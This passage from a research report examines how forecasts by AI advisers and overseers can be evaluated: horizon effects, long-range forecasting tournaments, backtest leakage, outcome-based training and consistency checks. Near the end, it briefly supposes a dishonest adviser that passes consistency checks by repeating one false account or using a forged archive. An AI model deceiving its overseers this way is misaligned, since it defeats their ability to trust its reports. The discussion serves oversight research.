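Questions also get easier as their resolution date approaches. Three months before a rate decision, the best available estimate of the chance of a cut might be 70%. A week before, after the central bank's last statements, it might be 95%, which lowers the irreducible error from 0.21 to about 0.05. Scores at different horizons therefore aren't comparable. If an overseer's error falls from 0.21 to 0.05, the whole improvement may come from new information rather than better judgment.

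When outcomes depend less on chance, a comparison needs fewer questions. Detecting a ten-point difference between two overseers takes about 660 questions when the true probability is 70% and about 150 when it is 95%. However, overseers probably make smaller mistakes when the answer is nearly obvious. If the difference shrinks to five points, the comparison at 95% takes about 600 questions, nearly as many as a ten-point difference takes at 70%. An adviser also has little to contribute at very short horizons.

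Skill can partly make up for the difficulty of forecasting further ahead. The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015, with questions mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the main result from the 2015 book *Superforecasting*: superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a later comparison by the company Good Judgment, reports that its superforecasters had lower average errors than users of its public site, no matter how far away the resolution date was.

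These results are about people with good records on one kind of question. Kokotajlo warns that the 300-day figure might not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather goes out of date in days while information about the climate lasts for decades. A lead at 300 days also doesn't guarantee a lead at ten years.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Very few studies can assess forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because they need precise forecasts that somebody recorded long ago. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency that measured the relevant figure stops measuring it reliably.

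Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, had suitable forecasts from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier research. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated forecasters from other fields. These are their average Brier scores (lower is better):

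| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

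Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Error also grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons was mostly in discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

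In the five-year column, the nuclear specialists' score was the same as the score for predicting that nothing would ever change. After 25 years, it was less than half the no-change score. An experimenter who stopped at five years could have concluded that the specialists' knowledge was worthless, or rewarded an adviser for always saying "no".

The evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than it appears in the tables, because it rests on about three events, however many forecasts people made about them. Tetlock and colleagues tested the advantage on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, treating each as separate. Only ten of these ended in a declaration, and all ten involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan accounts for five, and its nuclear tests followed India's in the same year.

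The questions may also have been easy. The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Another paper on these forecasts, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts had an AUC of 0.97, close to a perfect ranking. Non-specialists scored 0.89, perhaps partly because most people in 1997 could make some of the comparisons, such as ranking North Korea above Sweden, without special training.

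Still, the study is evidence that some things can be forecast 25 years ahead. Both groups also beat a rule that was given the number of events that would happen, but not which ones. On borders, however, people's credentials didn't indicate whose forecasts to trust.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave this an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but this is only one outcome. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

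Even someone who trusts the specialists' record learns little from it at longer range, because the specialists and the others gave nearly the same forecasts. The specialists' averages were 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, and the others' were 30% and 42%. The two groups did disagree on the forecasts that events could soon test.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people who disagreed about the distant future. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on particular threats. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with dates ranging from the next few years to 2100. The questions included the chance that each threat would drive humanity extinct.

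The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This resembles the incentive for a helpful adviser, who does well when the overseer does. But for a question about 2100, nobody could wait for the outcome to see whose forecast an argument had improved.

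Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

This result suggests that argument alone may not settle long-range questions. It is weaker evidence against debate as an oversight method, because the people arguing were also the people deciding. In a debate, a separate overseer with no position to defend decides, and such a person might have learned from the exchange.

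By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate when the experts were judged on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

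Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. An experimenter should score both rules alongside the overseers, especially at horizons of a few years.

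Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

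The experts were less surprised, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So although the two groups tied overall, their relative accuracy varied by subject.

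### Did the early results show whom to believe?

The AI results favour the experts, but they are a weaker reason to share the experts' fears about AI than they may seem. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the four outcomes as independent. All four happened largely because AI models improved faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

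Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would only favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves. A forecast of extinction also depends on whether people can control very capable systems and how governments respond. A mathematics benchmark doesn't measure either, so someone could have predicted all four results and still be wrong about the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants who had been most accurate so far were more pessimistic or more optimistic about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

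Early accuracy may still be useful. A set of 38 questions, many of them easy, measures individual skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The set also mixed questions about hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks, so it may not have measured the knowledge that matters for any one risk. Even a strong correlation would have shown only which long-range view the more accurate short-range forecasters preferred, not whether that view was right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead.

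### When a near question can stand in for a distant one

Experimenters can't wait until 2100, so they need near-term questions whose results carry over to long-range ones. The most important requirement is that the same causes drive both answers. For example, whether a country starts a nuclear weapons programme within two years is a reasonable stand-in for whether it tests a bomb within 15, since it can hardly test a bomb without a programme. An overseer who judges the first question well is probably using knowledge that also helps with the second.

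The January interest-rate question is a worse stand-in for the 2036 one than it looks, because the two forecasts depend on different things. The January forecast depends heavily on what central bank officials have recently said, while the 2036 forecast depends on productivity, public debt and perhaps a crisis that nobody has thought of. An overseer could become very good at catching advisers who misquote officials, but that skill would barely help with the 2036 forecast.

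Experimenters also need to know how strongly results on the near question predict results on the distant one. Even when the horizon stays the same, better forecasters tend to lose some of their advantage. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year of the IARPA tournament and the next, so someone one standard deviation above average in the first year would be expected to be about 0.65 standard deviations above average in the second. A longer horizon will usually weaken the correlation further, but no study in this area has measured by how much for people who receive AI advice.

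Finally, the stand-in fails if the world starts working differently in between. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 1% every year. Over a century, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose the risk is 1% a year for 25 years and 3% a year after that. The chance over the century becomes

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \times 0.97^{75} \approx 92\%.$$

The first 25 years are identical in the two cases, so a forecaster's record over that period, however good, can't show which figure is right. This problem particularly affects long-range questions about AI, because many disagreements are about whether more capable systems will behave as current ones do.

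Using short-range questions as a stand-in for long-range ones can also reward bad habits. Most things stay as they are over a few months, so an overseer who learns to reject every prediction of change will score well. The same habit does much more harm on long-range questions, as the 25-year nuclear forecasts show.

### Choosing questions for what their answers would change

A near-term question can be useful without resembling the distant one, provided its answer would change the distant forecast. Let $D$ be the distant event and $N$ the near one. Learning whether $N$ happens lowers the expected Brier score on $D$ by

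$$P(N)\,\bigl(1-P(N)\bigr)\,\bigl(P(D \mid N) - P(D \mid \text{not } N)\bigr)^2,$$

where $P(D \mid N)$ is the probability of $D$ if $N$ happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives $D$ a 20% chance. One candidate for $N$ is a toss-up that would move the forecast to 25% if it happened and to 15% if it didn't. Its answer is worth 0.0025. Another has only a 10% chance of happening, but would move the forecast to 65% if it did and to 15% if it didn't. Its answer is worth 0.0225, nine times as much, even though it would most likely move the forecast by only five points.

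One lopsided question in the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1, so the superforecasters could be right and gain almost no credibility.

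Such questions help to settle an argument only if both sides say beforehand how much each answer would change their views. Otherwise the losing side can decide afterwards that the question never mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to look for the sources of disagreement about AI. It brought together 11 sceptics, who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 people who were concerned that it might. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

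The weak point is the link between $N$ and $D$. The estimate that $N$ would raise the chance of $D$ to 65% is another long-range judgment, and no early result can confirm it. If an overseer accepts that figure from an adviser, the overseer may think events are testing the adviser's whole argument when they are testing only the easier half.

### AI systems at longer horizons

All the long-range results above are about people. No comparable record seems to exist for AI systems, and one would take a long time to build. ForecastBench includes some ten-year forecasts, but those collected in 2024 won't resolve until 2034.

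A 25-year record of GPT-4's forecasts would be complete in 2048. By then it would be mostly of historical interest, because it would be very weak evidence about that year's models. Human specialists' abilities change slowly, so their forecasts from 1997 are still some evidence about specialists today.

It isn't clear in advance whether AI systems would stay as accurate at longer range. If they forecast well mainly because they find and read more recent news than people can, their advantage should shrink at longer range, where recent news is less relevant. But simple trends did better than individual experts in the tournament, and an AI system can fit a trend to thousands of series without lapses in attention or bias toward a theory.

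Experimenters could at least measure how well results at 50 days carry over to one year. They could ask overseers about the same quantities at both horizons, with the same evidence and kinds of advice. The 50-day outcomes would give an early ranking of debate, consultancy and unaided judgment, and the one-year outcomes would show whether the ranking held. The experiment would need several hundred reasonably independent questions at each horizon, and the advisers would be out of date by the time it finished. But if the rankings agreed for several generations of advisers, developers would have some reason to rely on the 50-day results for the next generation.

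## Can past events stand in for future ones?

Experimenters don't have to wait for outcomes if the forecaster is a language model whose training data doesn't cover recent events. Suppose the data ends in June 2026. In December, an experimenter can ask the model to predict whether the European Central Bank would cut its deposit rate in September, and score the answer the same day. This is a backtest, which uses events that have already happened but limits the forecaster to information from before them. A team that needs 50 days for a live test could run several backtests in a week.

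The result means little if information about the outcome reaches the forecaster, a problem researchers call leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen and explains why even a backtest without leaks can mislead.

### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so an experimenter could use it in a backtest in 2025. But she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet.

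Paleka and colleagues checked two published sets of backtest questions for this problem. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set and at least 10% in the other needed no forecasting, because only one answer could have resolved them early. Getting 10% of the questions perfectly right for this reason would lower a model's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. That is twice the gain from correcting a ten-point error in every forecast. Experimenters can prevent this by using only questions that could have resolved either way by the date of the test.

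### Search results from the future

Forecasters need recent news, so experimenters often let a model search the web with a filter that excludes pages dated after a cutoff. But website owners update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

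El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common this is. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. An AI model rated the pages, and its ratings matched people's on 76% of a sample.

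The researchers then tested a forecasting model on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any search results, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked most. The difference probably overstates the effect of leaks in an ordinary backtest, where a model would have to find those pages among many others.

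Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, ran a more realistic comparison. Four models answered 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions using saved search results. In one condition the researchers filtered the results only by date. In another, a second AI model also removed results that seemed to contain later information. These are the scores out of 100 (higher is better):

| Model | No search | Date filter and content filter | Date filter alone |
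|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Adding the content filter lowered every model's score by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so a difference in filtering could affect a score more than the choice of model. But leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because the filter removed more than half of the results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of upcoming events.

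Some leaks also got through. In the main benchmark, an AI audit that people then checked found later facts in 137 of 10,000 filtered results (1.37%). If a forecast uses eight results and the leaks are evenly spread, about one forecast in ten includes a leak. The test also provides little evidence about longer horizons, because the models could search for anything published up to the day before the outcome.

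*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter defence for live searches. Its forecasting system filters results by date, uses an AI to check each result's content, sets date limits on its data tools, and blocks the websites that resolve the questions. But filtering individual pages can't correct how a search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology were prominent, probably because of the later pandemic. Using a simple word-matching program to search pages saved before the outcome avoids both problems, though it may find less useful evidence.

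### What the model already knows

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff date for a model, but they mean it as a rough guide for users. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the date for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The model may have guessed the date, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting, so its answer doesn't prove that it had later knowledge.

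The model's release date is a safer limit because developers don't usually change a released version. They may still change the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, so experimenters have to check those too. Using the release date also leaves fewer questions to test with. The most capable models tend to be the newest, and a model released three months ago can only be tested on questions with horizons of up to three months.

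An experimenter might try to get more questions by telling a model to ignore everything after an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions. As expected, the models did better on events from before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

Another comparison suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on later events. DeepSeek's training data ran to around the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's ended in September.

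Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. With the instruction in place, about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events. The models trained to reason at length referred to later events less often than the others but had a larger remaining gap in Brier score (0.097 compared with 0.067).

### Which past questions get asked

People who write questions after the event tend to ask about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found a question, generated from a news report, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. A model that recognises such questions can answer "yes" without knowing anything about the case.

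To measure these shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the wording of questions, without giving it any news. It reached about 80% accuracy on the set that included the Detroit question. The paper's main text gives this figure for yes-or-no questions, but the appendix gives it for questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On questions people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the model got only 55% and 59%, where guessing would get 50%. Experimenters can run the same check on their own questions before using them.

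Even well-chosen questions can give misleading results if they all come from one period. Paleka and colleagues give a simplified example in which many outcomes depend on a single coin toss, much as an election can affect a year of political news. If the coin lands heads, each event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event and has an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). A gambler who assumes heads and says 67% scores 0.64 after heads and 0.87 after tails. The gambler is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster in half of all backtests. Backtests with different starting dates will show that the gambler is worse, but adding more questions from the same year won't.

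### People can't forget

Human overseers can't forget an outcome they already know, so a backtest with them works only on events they are unlikely to have heard of, such as a small foreign election or a minor company's sales. Experimenters can ask afterwards whether anyone recognised the event and drop the answers of those who did. They also have to stop people from looking up the result. Even then, people may use an adviser differently on subjects they know nothing about.

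Model overseers are easier to test than human ones because an experimenter can choose a model whose training ended before the event. The adviser must not know the outcome either, because its arguments can pass that knowledge to the overseer. The experiment then becomes more like a debate about a story that only the advisers have read. Since the adviser is usually the newer model, its release date limits which questions the experimenter can use. Results from model overseers may also not apply to people, as Carro and colleagues' debate experiments suggest.

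As with answer keys, experimenters may also adjust a method until it scores well. They can limit this by setting aside some questions and using them only once, after settling on a method.

### Training a model on outcomes

Developers can also use past events to train forecasters. The model sees only news from before a certain date and makes a forecast, and later news determines its reward.

*Future-as-Label*, by researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, used this method on Qwen3-32B, an open model. An automated system wrote yes-or-no questions from news available at each cutoff date, and another AI model found the outcomes in later articles. This gave 5,120 training questions, mostly on politics, economics and business. Qwen3-32B's reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

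For each question the model made four attempts, and training encouraged those that earned more than the group's average. Suppose the attempts gave a rate cut 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group's average:

| Forecast | If the bank cuts | If it doesn't | Average if the true probability is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
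| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

If the bank cuts its rate, this one question pushes the model towards overconfidence. Over many similar questions, the 70% forecast earns the most.

On 293 Metaculus questions not used in training, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times larger, scored 0.211. Much of the gain may have come from better calibration. The original model's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, and correcting that alone would have lowered its score to roughly 0.20 or below.

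Leakage is also possible, because the test forecasts began in February 2025 and Qwen3, which has no official cutoff date, came out in April 2025. The original model had the same information and barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, but training might have taught it to make better use of outcomes it had partly memorized.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by testing only on events from May 2025 onwards. They also used questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, and training then rewards that reasoning, but lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a name.

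One AI model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another checked them. More than 40% of the questions the second model selected contained their own answers, so the researchers had it rewrite them and discarded any that still contained the answer. They kept 52,183 questions, about 7% of the drafts. Training a model on the original drafts made its forecasts worse.

The model gave one answer and a probability $q$ that it was correct. Its reward was

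$$\begin{cases} 1 + 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer was correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it was wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p + 2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The extra 1 for a correct answer encourages the model to attempt hard questions. Without this bonus, a correct answer given with 10% confidence earns only 0.19, and the trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% with the bonus.

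The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and tested it on 302 questions from five news outlets that they hadn't used for training. It scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on their version of the Brier rule, though some larger models gave more correct answers. It was also the most accurate model on 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark. On Metaculus questions, it beat several larger models but was clearly behind GPT-OSS-120B. Training on open-ended questions alone hadn't helped there, so the researchers had added 2,000 earlier Metaculus questions to the training set.

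Both projects trained forecasters, which could serve as better advisers. A developer could train a model overseer the same way, by showing it debates about past events and rewarding it for accurate final probabilities. Neither project tried this or showed that training on outcomes would make oversight unnecessary.

### Models whose knowledge ends decades ago

Researchers can't backtest a current model on a 25-year forecast, because its training data covers nearly all of the past 25 years. They can instead train a model only on text from before a chosen year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models of this kind and lists several others, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on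 English text from before 1913 and wrote 2,344 questions about historical events, partly to check that the model had no information about later events.

Models with an early training cutoff could help show whether short-range results carry over to long-range ones. An experimenter could assign models with a 1913 cutoff the roles of adviser and overseer, then ask them about events in 1914 and 1938. In an afternoon, the experimenter could find out whether debate beat consultancy at both horizons. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although some developers of these models include forecasting among their aims.

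The nearest result comes from talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026). Its developers measured how improbable short descriptions of later events were under the model. *Introducing talkie* reports that this improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about forecasting because a description's vocabulary, as well as its content, can make it improbable.

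These models are also much less capable than current ones, partly because old text is scarcer and much of it is badly transcribed. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, models trained on standard machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Prompting a modern model to write as if it lived in the past is no substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing, while a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided anachronisms but wrote less fluently.

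A long-range backtest would have its own selection problem, since anyone writing questions about 1938 knows what happened. Experimenters could generate the questions from templates, for example by asking about the population and exports of every country in an old yearbook. But the First World War and the Great Depression would affect many of the answers, so the number of independent questions would be far smaller than the total.

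### When a backtest is enough

A backtest deserves most trust when it compares two oversight methods with model overseers and meets these conditions:

- Every question opened after the release of every model in the experiment, including the advisers.
- All the evidence comes from pages that someone saved before the outcome.
- Each question could have resolved either way by the test date, and a model trained only on the wording of questions can't beat guessing.
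- The result holds for several separate periods.

Experimenters can't assume that leakage affects two methods equally and cancels out in the comparison. Debate might bring out a leaked fact that consultancy would not. In El Lahib and colleagues' test, strong leaks improved the Brier score by about 0.13. If such leaks reached overseers on an additional 7.5% of questions with debate than with consultancy, debate would appear better by about 0.01 even if it had no real advantage. Experimenters therefore need much stronger protection against leakage to measure a small gain than a large one.

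A live test is necessary before anyone claims that a method helps people forecast familiar events, or that an AI system is as accurate as superforecasters. It is also necessary when the adviser is too new to have enough usable past questions, or when researchers have used backtests to pick the best of many methods. Backtests can narrow 30 methods down to one, which researchers can then compare with unaided judgment in a single live test lasting months.

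## Can a forecast be checked before its outcome is known?

A backtest can show how well a model would have forecast last year's events, but it can't check the model's new forecast about 2036. Researchers have tried four ways to get some evidence sooner. They look for contradictions among a forecaster's answers, compare the answers with those of other skilled forecasters, ask a trusted researcher to investigate a few answers chosen at random, or test the forecaster in a simulated world.

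### Looking for contradictions

Probabilities must be logically consistent whatever the outcome. The chance that the European Central Bank cuts its deposit rate by 31 January and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. A cut by 30 April also can't be less likely than a cut by 31 January, because any cut made by 31 January has also been made by 30 April.

Suppose an adviser says there is an 80% chance that the bank will cut rates by January and, in a separate conversation, a 75% chance that it will do so by April. A trader could treat these forecasts as prices for contracts that pay one euro if the bank cuts by the given month, selling the January contract for 80 cents and buying the April contract for 75 cents. If the bank cuts by January, the two payments cancel and the trader keeps the five-cent difference. If it hasn't cut by April, neither contract pays and the trader still keeps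 five cents. If it cuts in between, the trader gains €1.05. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. When one can be made from an adviser's forecasts, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If the adviser gives 80% to a cut and 40% to no cut, the total is 20 points too high whatever the true probability is. The average squared error is smallest when each forecast is 10 points too high, so it must be at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. This calculation needs no outcomes, whereas detecting an error of that size from outcomes took about 660 questions in the earlier example of two overseers. However, the size of a contradiction doesn't set a maximum for the error. An adviser that gives 10% to a cut and 90% to no cut passes the check, but if the true probability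 of a cut is 80%, its average squared error is 0.49.

In 2023 language models failed such checks often. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Rule | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 175 | 53% | 11% |
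| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 104 | 31% | 13% |
| Quantities such as sporting records move in only one direction | 50 | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 69% | 59% |

Bayes' rule requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, since both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4's 59% rate of strong violations on this rule looks worse than it is, because violations are measured by the square root of the difference between the two sides. A gap of four percentage points therefore counts as strong, whereas the threshold for the negation check is 20 points.

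These checks appeal to people working on oversight because even a beginner can use them to recognise a mistake by a system that far outplays any human. In the same paper, one such system, Leela Chess Zero, sometimes rated a chess position very differently after the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in a way that couldn't affect the game. The ratings differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.09% of 200,000 positions. A program that searched for such failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

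Simple checks may also catch fewer errors in newer language models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Contradictions would be more useful if they also indicated how accurate a forecaster is on other questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten logical rules and a range of models from 2024. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it, then compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate:

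| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher combined figures, 0.85 and 0.66. The 0.92 is the best of ten results from a small group of related models, so it probably overstates how well that check would work on other models.

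The conditional check might still be more informative, because passing it takes some idea of how events are related. It requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, but fails this one because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. This may be because making answers consistent removes random error but not shared error. If a model's mistaken view of the economy puts all its answers off by ten percentage points, and random variation adds a typical error of five, the average squared error is $0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0125$.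 Averaging the forecasts from two versions of a question halves the random part, but the total only falls to about 0.0113.

A newer method reconciles related forecasts by examining the model's reasoning as well as its numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that this significantly improved both consistency and accuracy. Deciding which of two conflicting forecasts to change requires evidence about the world, since logic can show only that they conflict.

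No number of consistency checks can rule out a forecaster whose forecasts are consistent but wrong. An adviser could take its forecasts from a forged archive of next year's newspapers, giving 100% to every event in the archive and 0% to everything else. If the reports in the archive are consistent with each other, the forecasts pass every check, because they describe a single possible future in which each event either happens or doesn't. But if every report is false, every 100% forecast gets the worst possible Brier score.

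A developer who trained a model to be consistent could therefore end up with one that is only confident. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which trained models to avoid Dutch books, concludes that larger models had looked more coherent partly because they were "more confidently degenerate", and that its measure couldn't distinguish this from coherence.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might catch dishonest answers, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. An overseer would have to ask the adviser related questions in separate conversations, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Even then, an adviser that had settled on one false account could repeat it each time.

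### Paying judges to agree

An experimenter can compare a forecaster's answers with other people's instead of checking them against each other. Methods that pay judges according to other judges' answers are called peer prediction, and the Replication Markets team planned to use one.

In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring*, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's pay falls with the squared distance between their forecast $f$ and the other team's median $m$. A forecaster who is uncertain about $m$ expects a penalty of

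$$E\left[(f-m)^2\right] = \left(f - E[m]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(m),$$

which is smallest when $f$ is the median they expect. If they think the other team will work hard and reach the best available estimate, their own best estimate is also the best-paid answer.

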